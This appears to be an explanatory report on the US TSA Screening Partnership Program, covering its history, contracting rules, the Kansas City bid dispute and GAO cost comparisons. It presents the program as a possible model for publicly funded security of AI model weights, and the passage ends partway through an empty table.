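# The TSA Screening Partnership Program: privately staffed, federally funded airport screening as a model for securing AI developers

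## What is the Screening Partnership Program and where did it come from?

Under the Screening Partnership Program (SPP), the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) pays private companies to screen passengers and bags at airports that ask for it. TSA has been responsible for airport security since the attacks of September 2001, and it uses its own employees at most of the country's more than 400 commercial airports. At San Francisco International Airport, which handled 54.5 million passengers in 2025, the screeners work for a company called Covenant Aviation Security. "We have never actually had TSA screeners here," Eva Cheong, managing director of airport services, said in Airport Improvement's *How Privatized Screening is Reshaping Security at Select U.S. Airports* (2026). Kansas City and 18 other airports, eight of them in Montana, also have private screeners under the program.

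The federal government pays for all this from the budget line that funds its own screeners, so a contract uses money that TSA would otherwise have spent on federal staff. Most public evidence on the program comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2006) reports that Congress provided nearly $2.54 billion for screening staff in fiscal year 2006, including $139.6 million for contractors at the five airports that then had them.

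The company recruits, employs, trains and manages the screeners. According to TSA's web page *Screening Partnership Program*, contractors must follow the agency's standard operating procedures and use the screening machines it provides, not their own. The airport applies to switch to private screening, but the company's contract is with TSA.

Every commercial airport also has a Federal Security Director, the ranking TSA official there, who stays in charge of security whoever employs the screeners. The companies therefore have little room to do the job differently. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) explains that private screeners must meet the federal standards for hiring and training, follow the same procedures, and receive pay and benefits no lower than those of federal screeners. The companies do have some freedom in scheduling, recruiting and discipline. At Punta Gorda in Florida,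 another airport in the program, chief executive James Parish told Airport Improvement that passengers cannot tell the difference between private and federal screeners.

The program interests people looking for ways governments could help pay for security at AI developers. These companies hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Foreign states have reason to steal them, and a private firm may not want to bear the whole cost of keeping a state out. In airport screening, a government already pays a private workforce to do a security job to public standards, and auditors have followed the program for two decades.

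### When the airlines hired the screeners

Private screening is older than TSA. In the early 1970s, after a run of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, ordered airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. The federal government regarded security as part of an airline's or airport's cost of doing business, so the airlines paid for the checkpoints. Airlines could use their own employees, but most hired security companies. By 2000, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners. Large airports usually had several companies running checkpoints for different airlines.

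The FAA regulated the screening companies indirectly, through the airlines. Its regulations, in part 108 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, required each airline to have an approved security program, and every US airline adopted the same standard one. New screeners needed 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job, and did not have to be citizens. FAA agents posed as passengers and tried to carry guns and other test objects through checkpoints. When a screener missed one, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000, while the screening company answered to the airline. In 1996 Congress ordered the FAA to certify the companies, which would have given it direct authority over them, but by September 2001 the agency had still not issued the rule, nearly two and a half years after its target date.

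Screeners missed 13 percent of test objects in 1978, which the FAA and the airlines considered alarming at the time, and about 20 percent in 1987. Later results are secret, but GAO's auditors saw the figures for 1991 to 1999. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony to Congress, reported that detection had kept declining and that screeners did worse the more closely a test resembled what a terrorist might try.

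In 1999 the FAA's score for screeners rose even though, as GAO pointed out, nothing had improved. The FAA reported a single score for two kinds of test, one with standard objects and a much harder one with simulated bombs, and that year it ran more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones. Comparisons of federal and private screeners can be misleading in the same way if the two groups are tested with different mixes of objects.

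Auditors put much of the blame on turnover, which averaged 126 percent at 19 large airports from May 1998 to April 1999. San Francisco reported 110 percent, Atlanta 375 percent and St. Louis 416 percent. At one airport that GAO visited, 993 people trained as screeners over about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end. An earlier study found that about nine in ten screeners at any given checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

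Both the FAA and the industry thought low pay was a large part of the reason. At 14 of the 19 largest airports, some companies started screeners at $6.00 an hour or less, and at five of those airports the starting wage was the legal minimum, $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour while a fast-food restaurant there offered $7. The work was also dull, because screeners spent hours watching a monitor for something that almost never appeared. FAA researchers thought the companies were hiring people without the aptitude for it.

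Private staffing alone may not explain these problems. GAO staff visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where security companies also commonly staffed the checkpoints. Turnover in those countries was about 50 percent a year or less, and in one of them it was under 5 percent. When the FAA ran a joint test with one of the five, that country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners.

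The terms of employment differed considerably from the American ones. Belgian screeners earned about $14 an hour, and French screeners trained for 60 hours. In the Netherlands the government was responsible for screening and hired a company to do it under police supervision, which is close to what the United States would soon try at five airports. The five governments would not share performance data, so GAO could not tell which of the differences mattered, if any did. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that contract screeners were bound to do badly. The American system stood apart because the airlines chose the companies, and the companies paid about as little as the law allowed.

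### The bargain of November 2001

On 21 September 2001, ten days after the attacks, GAO's Gerald Dillingham told a House subcommittee that nobody yet fully knew which weaknesses in aviation security had contributed to them. He outlined four options for who could be responsible for screening: the airlines under stricter rules, the airports, a new federal agency, or a government corporation. Any of these, he said, could use its own staff or hire a contractor. GAO had surveyed airline and airport officials before the attacks. Most of them expected screening to improve under federal control, though few had assessed the federal options in any detail.

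Congress fought mainly over who should employ the screeners. *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in December 2001, describes the debate. On 11 October the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill that made screeners federal employees under the Attorney General. On 1 November the House passed a bill that created a new agency, TSA, inside the Department of Transportation and let the agency's head use contractors. Most of the House bill's supporters wanted contract screeners working under uniformed federal supervisors, and President George W. Bush backed the bill.

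Supporters of federal screeners argued that profit-driven contractors had failed for years and that adding federal supervision would not change enough. They also thought that federal officers at the checkpoint would do most to bring the public back to flying. Opponents cited the FAA's estimate that federal screening would require 28,000 full-time staff and cost roughly $1.8 billion a year. They warned that a federal bureaucracy could become just as ineffective at a much higher cost. They also argued that managers needed to be able to dismiss poor screeners quickly, which civil service law would make hard.

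By the time the House and Senate met to reconcile their bills, the question was largely whether travelers would feel safer with federal screeners than with contractors under federal managers. No one had yet tried contract screeners under close federal supervision in the United States.

President Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) on 19 November 2001. It combined the House's proposal for a new agency in the Department of Transportation with the Senate's for federal screeners, whom the new agency, TSA, had to put in place within a year. Congress partly addressed the worry about discipline by letting TSA dismiss the screeners at will and barring them from striking. Passengers would help cover the cost by paying $2.50 each time they boarded, up to $5 for a one-way trip. According to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening*, TSA had deployed more than 50,000 screeners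 at over 440 airports by September 2003, well above the FAA's estimate of 28,000.

Section 108 of the Act preserved the private option in two parts. The first, section 44919 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2011), let TSA run a pilot with private screeners at no more than one airport from each of its five risk categories. The government had to supply the supervisors and law enforcement officers at each airport. When the pilot ended, a participating airport could keep its private company or switch to federal screeners. The second, section 44920, opened the private option to every commercial airport three years after the Act became law. The pilot was more or less the House's plan at five airports, and section 44920 gave the plan's supporters a chance to extend it later.

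In 2018, Congress gave the pilot's section number to TSA's PreCheck program (U.S. Code, 2023). Section 44920 is still in force, under the title "Screening partnership program".

### The pilot, 2002 to 2004

TSA sorts airports into five risk categories (X, I, II, III and IV) based on factors such as yearly takeoffs and landings and special security considerations. Category X airports generally board the most passengers and category IV airports the fewest. For the pilot, TSA chose one applicant airport from each category and selected four companies by competition. Private screening under TSA began on 19 November 2002, exactly one year after the Act.

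| Airport | Risk category at the time | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | X | Covenant Aviation Security |
| Kansas City, Missouri | I | FirstLine Transportation Security |
| Rochester, New York | II | McNeil Security International |
| Jackson Hole, Wyoming | III | Jackson Hole Airport Board |
| Tupelo, Mississippi | IV | Covenant Aviation Security |

Rochester has since moved up to category I, according to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015). Jackson Hole differed from the other airports because the board that runs the airport also acted as the screening company.

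TSA said it only wanted to find out whether private screening under its oversight was feasible in the conditions after the attacks. The Act required each company to provide at least the level of protection that federal staff would have provided at that airport, and a US citizen had to own and control the company. Screeners had to be US citizens or nationals with a high school diploma or its equivalent, know English well and pass a criminal background check. Companies also had to match federal pay and benefits, which removed the cause that auditors had most often blamed for the failures of the 1990s. Unlike the old system, the pilot put companies in charge of a workforce whose wages, training and procedures the government had largely fixed, so the main thing left to vary was the management.

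The pilot could show that private screening was workable, which is what TSA had asked for, but it was a poor way to find out whether private screeners were better or worse than federal ones. Only five airports took part, all of them volunteers, with one in each category. Nobody could have told whether a good or bad result at Tupelo came from the company, the airport or the use of private screeners. A consultant working for TSA brought in ten more airports for comparison.

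Its findings did not affect when other airports could apply, because the Act had already fixed the date. The pilot ended on 18 November 2004 and applications opened the next day. TSA set up the SPP to handle them. All five pilot airports applied and were accepted, and TSA extended their existing contractors' contracts, without competition, to May 2006. Sioux Falls in South Dakota was the first airport from outside the pilot to join, when a contractor took over from its federal screeners in February 2006. Elko in Nevada had applied in November 2004 and hoped to act as its own contractor, much as Jackson Hole had. TSA interpreted the law's phrase "private screening company" to exclude public bodies that are not independent of their city or county, and Elko withdrew in September 2005.

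The division of roles was also less clear in those first years than a summary suggests. All four contractors told GAO that TSA had not properly defined the roles of its own airport staff, and 18 of 25 Federal Security Directors agreed, as did the consultants who had assessed the pilot. TSA described the roles in an August 2005 transition plan but never gave the contractors the details, because headquarters officials assumed the Federal Security Directors would pass them on.

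## How does an airport switch to private screeners, and who controls what afterwards?

An airport that wants private screeners applies to TSA through its Federal Security Director. Under section 44920 of the U.S. Code, TSA must approve the application if it determines that the change would not compromise security or harm the cost-efficiency or effectiveness of screening at that airport. The airport does not have to show that a company would screen better than TSA. Before 2012 the law said only that TSA "may approve" applications, which allowed the agency to nearly freeze the program in 2011.

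TSA still decides whether replacing its own screeners would do harm. Within 60 days of denying an application, it must send the airport a written report, with a copy to two congressional committees, that gives its findings, the results of any cost or security analysis, and advice on how to fix the problem. Section 44920 itself provides no appeal, but an airport can apply again. TSA denied six airports in 2011, and GAO found that four of them reapplied after the law changed and won approval.

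The first airports to use the new test had trouble with it. TSA's form asked them for information for judging security and cost, but TSA had not explained how it would assess the answers. Three of the five operators that had applied on the new form told GAO they needed more guidance. By contrast, Airport Improvement's *Airports Partner with TSA for Private Screening Program* reports that the deputy director of Bozeman Yellowstone International in Montana, which applied in June 2012, remembered a streamlined process with few hurdles.

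The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 set the current timetable. TSA has 60 days to approve or deny an application, half the time it had before. It should then sign a contract within 120 days of approval "to the extent practicable". According to TSA's web page on the program, the company then has up to another 120 days to take over, depending on the size of the airport. Without delays, the whole process takes up to about ten months.

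Earlier conversions took much longer. TSA approved Glacier Park International, also in Montana, on 28 June 2012, according to the Flathead Beacon, a local newspaper. TSA did not award a contract until May 2014, and the contractor's screeners took over that autumn.

The 2018 Act also changed the airport's role in choosing the company. From 2012, an airport applying to the program had to recommend a company, but TSA did not have to follow the recommendation, and the company still had to compete for the contract. Now TSA gives the airport a list of qualified companies, and the airport may nominate one person to help evaluate the bids. The contract is with TSA, so the airport does not pay for the screening or direct the screeners.

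### The ceiling on bids

Before companies bid, TSA sets a maximum price for bids, which it calls the cost efficiency number. It starts with the TSA cost estimate, which is what the agency expects one year of screening at that airport would cost with its own staff. As GAO described the process in 2015, TSA extends this estimate over the life of the contract, usually a base year and four option years (years that TSA can add without a new competition), and adjusts it for inflation. It then adds 10 percent of one year's personnel cost to cover the changeover. The 10 percent comes from a White House budget office circular on comparing an agency's costs with a contractor's.

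If E is the one-year estimate, P the yearly personnel cost and i the inflation rate, the ceiling is roughly:

E + E(1 + i) + E(1 + i)² + E(1 + i)³ + E(1 + i)⁴ + 0.1P

Suppose TSA would spend $10 million a year at an airport, including $8 million on personnel, and expects 2 percent inflation. Its spending over five years would total about $52.0 million. Adding the $0.8 million transition allowance gives a ceiling of about $52.8 million, so a $53 million bid would be ineligible however good the company's plan.

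TSA simplifies the calculation by assuming that staffing will stay at its level at the time of the tender for five years, even if the airport is about to open a terminal. It also assumes that its own screeners would earn about what the contractor pays.

The cost ceiling began as TSA's reading of the 2012 law, which said only that approval must not harm cost-efficiency. TSA argued that if it paid a contractor more than its own cost, it would have to cut staff at other airports. In 2013 a Senate statement said TSA was expected to reject new contracts that cost more than federal screening, while a House committee told TSA to stop turning contracts down based solely on its own cost comparison.

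The 2018 Act requires a contractor's price to be no higher than "the cost to the Federal Government" of doing the screening itself. That arguably covers more costs than TSA's estimate, which in 2015 counted only those in TSA's own budget.

Bids at or below the ceiling compete on what federal procurement rules call best value, which lets an agency pay more for a better proposal. TSA has judged bids on these factors:

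- how the company would schedule and run the checkpoints (the most important technical factor);
- how it would manage the program;
- logistics and training, and the handover (equally important);
- its past performance;
- its price, which counts for about as much as all the technical factors together.

TSA also checks that each bid's price is not unrealistically low and that it covers the pay the law requires. Neither the lowest price nor the best technical rating guarantees a win. The winning bids that GAO examined were below the ceiling.

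### Fixed prices and the floor under pay

TSA has mostly used firm-fixed-price contracts in its more recent tenders. The company agrees to a set price and takes the loss if overtime or turnover pushes its costs above it. Some earlier contracts were cost-reimbursable, so the government paid the company's allowable costs and bore most of the risk of an overrun. Federal rules allow such contracts when an agency cannot define the work well enough to price it in advance. TSA officials told GAO that they could now define screening clearly enough for a fixed price, though they might consider other kinds of contract in future.

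TSA pays more than the fixed contract price when it asks for work the contract doesn't cover. One change, to add staff for new body scanners, raised a contract's value by about $2.1 million, while another, for extra training, added about $1,500. TSA did not update its own estimate of the cost of federal screening to match such changes, so a contract could end up costing more than the original ceiling without anyone knowing whether federal screening would have cost more too. GAO recommended that TSA update its estimate when contracts change, and TSA agreed to compare the two figures every year.

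The contracts also included optional items for emergencies, such as extra screening when the threat level rises. TSA would reimburse that work at cost, so the government kept the financial risk for the work that was hardest to predict. TSA left these items out when it compared bids with the ceiling, and as of August 2015 it had never used them.

Screening companies must match federal pay and benefits, which limits how low they can bid. For years TSA thought this requirement conflicted with the Service Contract Act of 1965, which requires companies with federal service contracts to pay at least the wages that the Department of Labor sets. In September 2014 TSA decided to put both requirements into its contracts and have companies pay whichever wage was higher. San Francisco's screeners had the program's only union agreement at the time, so their pay followed that agreement. If a new company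 took over, it would have to pay those wages for a year.

Because there is a minimum for wages and a maximum for the price, a bidder can lower its bid in only a few ways. It can schedule fewer hours, use more part-time staff, spend less on management or accept a smaller profit. The dispute over the Kansas City contract was largely about whether a company had taken these savings too far.

### Kansas City, 2010 to 2014

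FirstLine Transportation Security had screened passengers at Kansas City since the pilot. Its 2006 contract, which Defense Daily valued at up to $173 million, expired on 30 September 2010. TSA opened bidding for the next contract that April, and in 2011 it chose Akal Security, at $150.8 million over five years. FirstLine sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which blocked the award. According to GovLoop, a website for government employees, TSA had promised to choose on best value but had picked the cheapest acceptable bid, and the deciding official had not fully documented the trade-off.

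TSA started the tender again in July 2012. FirstLine challenged the new terms and lost, although TSA cleared up an ambiguity that the court had noticed. TSA received eight proposals and in February 2014 chose Akal again, this time for $108,878,523.97 (TSA, 2014), about 23 percent below the ceiling of $140,962,841.47.

FirstLine sued a third time. Judge Thomas Wheeler's opinion in *FirstLine Transportation Security, Inc. v. The United States* (2014) describes how TSA had made its choice. TSA had given both companies the same rating on every factor except price, so price decided the contract. FirstLine had done the job for twelve years, while Akal had never worked in the program and had not read TSA's standard operating procedures. TSA shows these to bidders only after a security check, and Akal had not taken the steps needed to see them.

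FirstLine argued that Akal's bid was low because it planned too few hours, especially for senior screeners. If the hours ran short, Akal would have to either break TSA's staffing rules or bill the government for more. FirstLine also said that Akal's pay packages were worth less than its own, so experienced screeners would leave. Finally, it said that Akal had little reason to do more than the minimum because it had asked for a very small award fee, the extra payment a contractor can earn by performing well.

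Wheeler could not at first tell whether TSA had considered these risks, so in June 2014 he sent the case back to the agency with six questions. TSA replied that Akal's hours were close to the 587,246 that its own staffing model called for, and that FirstLine had a history of proposing more hours than it billed. The agency thought Akal's part-time staff would make busy periods easier to cover, and that bonuses for individual screeners would make up for the small fee. In November 2014 Wheeler upheld the award, though he called the process "far from a model procurement".

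Wheeler had to decide only whether TSA had a rational basis for its choice, and courts defer most heavily to agencies on technical ratings, so the ruling does not establish that Akal's plan was good. FirstLine's objection still seems to me a serious one about the program in general. When the government fixes the wages, procedures and equipment, a low bid is likely to mean fewer people at the checkpoint or a smaller profit for the company, and TSA needs to be able to tell which.

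Because of the litigation, the old contractor, FirstLine, also stayed on under a series of short-term contracts for more than four years after its own contract had expired. Even after the ruling, TSA had to negotiate with both companies over the handover.

In 2015 TSA changed how it buys screening. Companies now compete once for a place in a pool of pre-qualified contractors, and when an airport needs a company, pool members bid for the work. TSA expected this to be quicker because it would not have to assess every aspect of a company's abilities each time. It planned to keep the price ceiling and to keep choosing by best value. GovConWire reported that more than 80 bidders applied and 15 teams won places in an arrangement worth up to $3.3 billion over ten years. TSA later listed 27 members. One is the Jackson Hole Airport Board, so a public body that runs an airport can still qualify as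 a screening company.

### The handover in western Montana

The new company usually hopes to hire most of the federal screeners already at the airport, because they know the job. In 2014 TSA turned over screening at four airports in western Montana (Bozeman, Glacier Park, Butte and West Yellowstone) at about the same time to a joint venture between FirstLine and Comprehensive Security Services. Both TSA and the contractor expected 90 percent of the federal screeners to accept the contractor's job offers, but only 50 percent did.

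TSA had offered the screeners a transfer to another airport with federal screening and $10,000 toward the move. The contractor told GAO that it had not known the full extent of this offer. It also said TSA was slow to send the names and background-check records of the screeners who planned to stay, which left it less time to hire and train replacements. Glacier Park had 32 full- and part-time TSA officers in 2012. At an airport of that size, the contractor has about three jobs to fill if 90 percent of the screeners accept its job offers, and 16 if half do.

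TSA sent staff to keep the checkpoints running while the contractor recruited. At Bozeman the changeover began in September and finished by November, and airport management remembered it as going well. That may be partly because TSA's staff filled in. TSA then extended the standard handover from 90 to 120 days, and the next three airports switched on time.

TSA ended the joint venture's contract for default on 1 October 2015, about 13 months after the private screeners started, according to Defense Daily's *TSA Terminates SPP Contract with Joint Venture, Awards Work to Trinity*. TSA hired Trinity Technology Group, which already screened passengers at five airports in eastern Montana, to take over for one year. *Security Screening Services to include comprehensive screening of passengers and baggage* (2015), TSA's notice justifying an award without full competition, put the cost at $7.84 million.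 That was over a third more than the joint venture's contract, which had been worth up to $28.6 million over five years, or about $5.7 million a year.

After a default, the government can try to recover that kind of difference from the failed contractor. TSA tried this, and the joint venture contested both the charge and the default. They settled through a mediator, and Vergilio (2017) dismissed the case, *CSSI First Line JV 1 v. Department of Homeland Security*. The order gives no reason for the default, so it may or may not have been related to the staffing trouble of 2014. Either way, a fixed price protected the government against the company's overruns only while the company kept the contract.

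An airport can also return to federal screening. In July 2023 Bozeman's airport board voted unanimously to ask for federal screeners, and TSA (2023) announced that they would start on 8 October. The switch took less than three months and required no tender. TSA offered the contractor's screeners federal jobs at no less than their current hourly pay, with full-time benefits even for part-time staff and the chance to transfer to most other US airports after a year. A private company with a contract at one airport would struggle to match the transfer option, even if it met the pay rule exactly. Jackson Hole returned to federal screening the same year, and TSA made the contract screeners there a similar offer (TSA, 2023).

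### Who decides what

Once private screeners are in place, the decisions divide roughly like this:

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which company gets the contract, and whether it keeps it | TSA |
| Screening procedures and equipment | TSA |
| Standards for hiring, vetting and training | TSA |
| Response to a security incident | Federal Security Director |
| Whom to hire, promote, reward or dismiss | Company |
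| Shifts, and the mix of full-time and part-time staff | Company, within TSA's procedures |
| Whether to apply, or to ask for federal screeners back | Airport |

TSA says it monitors a contractor's performance, not its staffing levels, but its procedures still set some minimums. At Kansas City, the procedures set how many lanes one lead screener could cover and required a supervisor at every checkpoint. Those supervisors worked for the contractor and needed a secret-level security clearance. As in the pilot, TSA also supplies federal supervisors, so a private checkpoint has two layers of supervision.

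Punta Gorda's managers wanted private screeners largely because of scheduling. Chief operating officer Ray Laroche told Airport Improvement that TSA used to close the checkpoint at a set time even when flights were running late, and passengers who had waited outside missed their planes. He said a contractor will keep a small crew on until everyone has left.

Companies also say they hire faster. Robert Hyde, chief operating officer of Punta Gorda's contractor, Aviation Security Management, said it hires a screener in four to six weeks, compared with an average of about 275 days at TSA. His company stands to gain from that comparison. Private recruits go through the same background and medical checks as federal ones. Officials at Great Falls, another Montana airport in the program, told the local television station KXLH that their contractor had filled shifts faster than the federal system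 allowed.

A TSA employee audits each contractor every day to see that screeners follow the procedures, and TSA holds a monthly call with the company about its performance. Since 2018 the law has required TSA to run covert tests on private screeners and to support their remedial training. TSA may suspend or end a contract if a company repeatedly breaks the rules on hiring, training or screening. Some Federal Security Directors told GAO that they liked having less personnel management.

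The airport can influence screening but has no authority over it. San Francisco airport's managers meet TSA every two weeks to go over passenger forecasts, and TSA briefs the contractor's screeners three times a day. When the airport wanted screeners to take its customer service training, the contractor, Covenant, agreed to pay them for their time. The 2018 Act requires TSA to encourage airports in the program to suggest new screening methods and technology, but TSA decides whether to test or adopt them.

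## Do private screeners cost the government less?

Because bids are capped, every new contract starts with a projected saving. For years, though, TSA estimated that private screening cost more than its own, at first by about 17 percent. The figures differ mainly because TSA, Congress and the auditors have counted different costs.

Every comparison is also difficult because an airport has either federal or private screeners, not both at once. An analyst must either estimate what the other kind of screening would have cost at the same airport or compare different airports.

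### From 17 percent more to less than 1 percent

In May 2007, TSA hired Catapult Consultants for $442,521 to compare private and federal screening. TSA expected more airports to apply and wanted to know how that would affect its budget. In December, Catapult reported that private screening had historically cost 9 to 17 percent more. TSA then did its own study with a different method and put the gap at 17.4 percent in February 2008. According to GAO, the agency treated its own study as the official one.

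TSA compared the 2007 invoices from contractors at six airports with an estimate of what it would have spent using its own staff. It used the contractors' wage rates for both, so hourly pay did not explain why the contractors cost more. TSA attributed the difference to an extra layer of management. It argued that law and agency policy gave contractors little freedom over staffing, pay or operations, so they could not do the job much more cheaply, and they also had to pay their own managers.

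In January 2009 GAO listed seven weaknesses in TSA's cost comparison, but the effect of only one was measured. That weakness was that TSA had counted only its own spending. Federal screeners also cost the government money through workers' compensation, liability insurance and pensions, and some of that falls on other agencies' budgets. A contractor covers such costs out of its price and pays corporate tax on its profit, so part of the contract money returns to the Treasury. At GAO's request, TSA redid the calculation with some of these items included, and the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.5 percent. Counting the full cost of federal pensions would have narrowed it further.

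TSA had also not considered whether its own administrative staff at private airports duplicated the contractor's. This could matter a great deal, because overhead and administration made up half of the $14 million cost gap that TSA estimated at one airport GAO visited. Contractors at four of the six private airports GAO visited said there was unnecessary duplication, and one said TSA's screening managers did the same job as its own supervisors. TSA officials at three of the airports disagreed. GAO compared organization charts and saw no obvious duplication, but its visits did not settle the question.

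The other five weaknesses made the 17.4 percent hard to check or to trust as a forecast:

- TSA compared actual invoices with an estimate of its own costs in the first year after a switch, and the estimate was much less certain than the invoices.
- It did not test how the result would change if its assumptions were wrong, or relate cost to how well the screeners performed.
- It used a single year, 2007. TSA assumed, for example, that it would have no workers' compensation claims in its first year at an airport, though it would probably have some later.
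- It did not check that the cost data were reliable, or describe its method well enough for someone else to repeat the study.
- It did not write down the reasons for its main assumptions. Officials offered to talk the auditors through them instead.

TSA replied that it had only wanted to know how the program affected its own budget. That was a reasonable question, and answering it did not require counting other agencies' costs. But leaving them out made the study a poor guide for Congress, which also pays for the pensions. GAO advised against using the study as the sole support for any major decision about the program.

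TSA sent GAO a revised cost comparison on 4 January 2011, the same month that it nearly froze the program. It now expected private screening to cost 3 percent more than federal screening in 2011. TSA had added the missing insurance, pension and tax items, allowed for overlapping staff, and used several years of data. In a letter that March, GAO said these changes had narrowed the gap and called the new comparison a more reasonable basis for judging cost. It found that TSA had generally addressed three of the seven weaknesses and partly addressed the other four. GAO had not independently checked TSA's calculations.

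The Washington Times (2011) reported that a congressional critic of TSA accused the agency of getting the earlier figure wrong to keep contractors out. In 2009, GAO had instead attributed the problem to the study's narrow purpose and the available data. Still, TSA's estimate was high because it left out some costs of federal screening, and the gap shrank once TSA included them.

By 2013 the gap had shrunk to less than 1 percent, with federal screeners cheaper, according to a TSA estimate that GAO later reported. TSA had not properly measured the uncertainty in its estimates, and slightly different assumptions about staffing or wages could easily have reversed the result.

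### Los Angeles against San Francisco

In June 2011 Republican staff on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee reached the opposite conclusion in a report titled *TSA Ignores More Cost-Effective Screening Model* (HSToday, *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening*, 2011). The staff compared Los Angeles International, which has federal screeners, with San Francisco, which has private ones. They found that screening cost $4.22 per passenger at Los Angeles and $2.42 at San Francisco, or 43 percent less (Government Executive, *GOP report says private airport screeners can do more for less*, 2011). The committee's chairman, John Mica of Florida, said the government could save $1 billion over five years by using private screeners at the country's 34 largest airports.

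The staff chose the two airports because both were large hubs in the same region with similar traffic. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that "a case study on two hand-picked airports" should not become a model for the whole country. His objection seems right about the billion-dollar figure. TSA's studies at least compared each airport with an estimate for the same airport. The committee's method attributed the whole difference between two airports to who employed the screeners, although terminal layout and flight schedules also affect how many screeners an airport needs. Thompson also said that TSA had shown private screeners to be "inherently more costly", but by then TSA had lowered its own figure to 3 percent.

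Mica said that much of the difference came from turnover. About 14 percent of screeners left each year at Los Angeles and about 9 percent at San Francisco. Recruiting and training cost about $17,700 per screener at Los Angeles and $6,200 at San Francisco. If those are costs per new recruit, turnover cost about $2,500 a year per job at Los Angeles and about $560 at San Francisco.

Lower turnover saves money, but too little to explain the gap. The Daily Signal, an outlet of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted another committee estimate that private screening would save $38.6 million a year at Los Angeles and need 867 fewer people. That is about $44,500 for each job removed, while lower turnover would save about $1,900 per job. Most of the claimed saving therefore seems to depend on having fewer screeners. San Francisco's contractor may have scheduled its staff better, or the airport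 may have been easier to staff, but comparing two airports is not enough to tell which.

Congress then directed TSA, in a statement accompanying its 2014 budget, to commission an independent study. The contractor finished it in November 2014, and GAO reviewed it the following June. GAO credited the contractor with comparing costs consistently between the two groups of airports, but criticized it for basing five-year estimates on data from fiscal year 2013 alone. Staffing and wages change from year to year, so an unusual 2013 would have distorted all five years. The contractor disputed some of the criticisms, and GAO stood by them. GAO's published summary does not include the study's cost result.

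### What the auditors found in 2015

TSA wrote a new method for estimating costs in 2013, after Congress changed the approval test. In November 2015 GAO published an audit of that method and of six official estimates covering 13 airports. GAO rated the estimates on the four qualities its cost guide requires. They were substantially comprehensive and well documented, but only partially accurate and credible. Under the guide, an estimate that falls short on any of the four is not reliable.

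TSA still left some costs out of its official estimate, though it had calculated them. Other parts of the government bore these costs, mainly some retirement benefits, liability insurance and forgone corporate tax. The auditors added them and found that TSA's estimate covered an average of 91 percent of total federal cost. The omitted share ranged from 7 to 17 percent, depending on the airport.

TSA explained that Congress gives it no money for those costs. GAO took no position on whether TSA should absorb them, but it wanted TSA to report them because a comparison that omits them understates the cost of federal screening. A White House circular also calls for agencies to count the full cost to the government. The circular does not strictly apply to this program, but TSA follows it when adding a transition allowance to the bid ceiling.

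The auditors also found that TSA had not always recorded where its labor rates came from or how it had adjusted them, even though labor made up an average of 76 percent of the estimated federal cost. TSA did not update its estimates after awarding contracts, and it did no formal sensitivity analysis, which means varying one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. It analyzed the uncertainty in staff numbers, but not in a way that showed how likely actual costs were to match the estimate.

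To show what was missing, GAO took TSA's estimate for one airport and varied the assumptions about wages, staffing and attrition. It found a 94.5 percent chance that actual costs would be no higher than the estimate. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, said TSA's other estimates would probably be as reliable. GAO replied that it had included only some of the risks and had meant the analysis as an example.

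A 94.5 percent chance that costs would not exceed TSA's estimate means the estimate was probably too high, at least at that airport. A neutral estimate should be about as likely to turn out too low as too high. An inflated estimate would be a generous ceiling for bids, and a company could come in well below it without being especially efficient. The missing federal costs have the opposite effect, because they make federal screening look cheaper than it is. The audit measured the missing costs at 13 airports but checked for an overestimate at only one, so one effect can't be subtracted from the other.

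TSA was also making two comparisons that did not match, one to set the ceiling on bids and the other for an internal report it had produced annually since 2013.

| | Bid ceiling | Annual internal report |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of federal screeners | Similar to the contractor's rate | Average federal rate, adjusted for location |
| Retirement, insurance and forgone tax | Left out | Included |
| Effect of contract changes | Not tracked after award | Added to the contractor's cost but not to TSA's |

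The annual report came closer to what Congress wanted to know, but its last line was biased against the contractor, because when TSA asked for extra work, the private cost rose but the federal cost did not. TSA did not give these reports to Congress, saying it had written them for internal use. The reports it sent to Congress twice a year contained no cost comparison.

### Why the winning bids look cheap

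GAO compared prices with TSA's ceiling at 13 of the 14 airports whose contracts TSA had awarded with that ceiling in place. It left out Kansas City, where the contract dispute was not yet settled. Prices were 2 to 19 percent below the ceiling, with an average of 11 percent.

Part of this result was automatic, because TSA could not record a saving below zero. If every bidder at an airport had asked for more than TSA's estimate, the agency would have awarded no contract, and that airport would not have lowered the average saving. The ceiling also included a changeover allowance, which let bidders ask for slightly more.

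A company needed only to match the ceiling to qualify, but most bid well under it, presumably because they were competing on price. This is some evidence that companies expected to do the work for less than TSA's estimate. It is harder to say how much less than TSA's real cost they expected to spend, because the estimate may include a cushion. The auditors thought the government could save more if other airports joined and the pattern held, but they said this would need further analysis.

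Here is an illustration with round numbers based on the audit's averages. They do not describe any real airport.

Suppose TSA would spend $10.0 million a year to screen at an airport. If that is 91 percent of the total federal cost, the total is about $11.0 million. A winning bid 11 percent below TSA's estimate is $8.9 million, which saves $1.1 million (11 percent) on TSA's books and $2.1 million (19 percent) for the government as a whole.

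Both figures are correct for the costs they include, but the choice between them affects which bids TSA accepts. A bid of $10.5 million would cost TSA half a million dollars more than using its own screeners, so the agency would reject it under its 2015 policy. Accepting it, however, would save the government as a whole half a million. Rejecting the bid would protect TSA's budget, which has to pay for all the other airports, at some expense to the taxpayer. The wording of the 2018 law could therefore matter, because it limits the price to the cost to the federal government.

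If TSA installs body scanners a year later and the contractor needs $1.2 million a year for the extra staff, the contract rises to $10.1 million.

| Comparison | Federal cost | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
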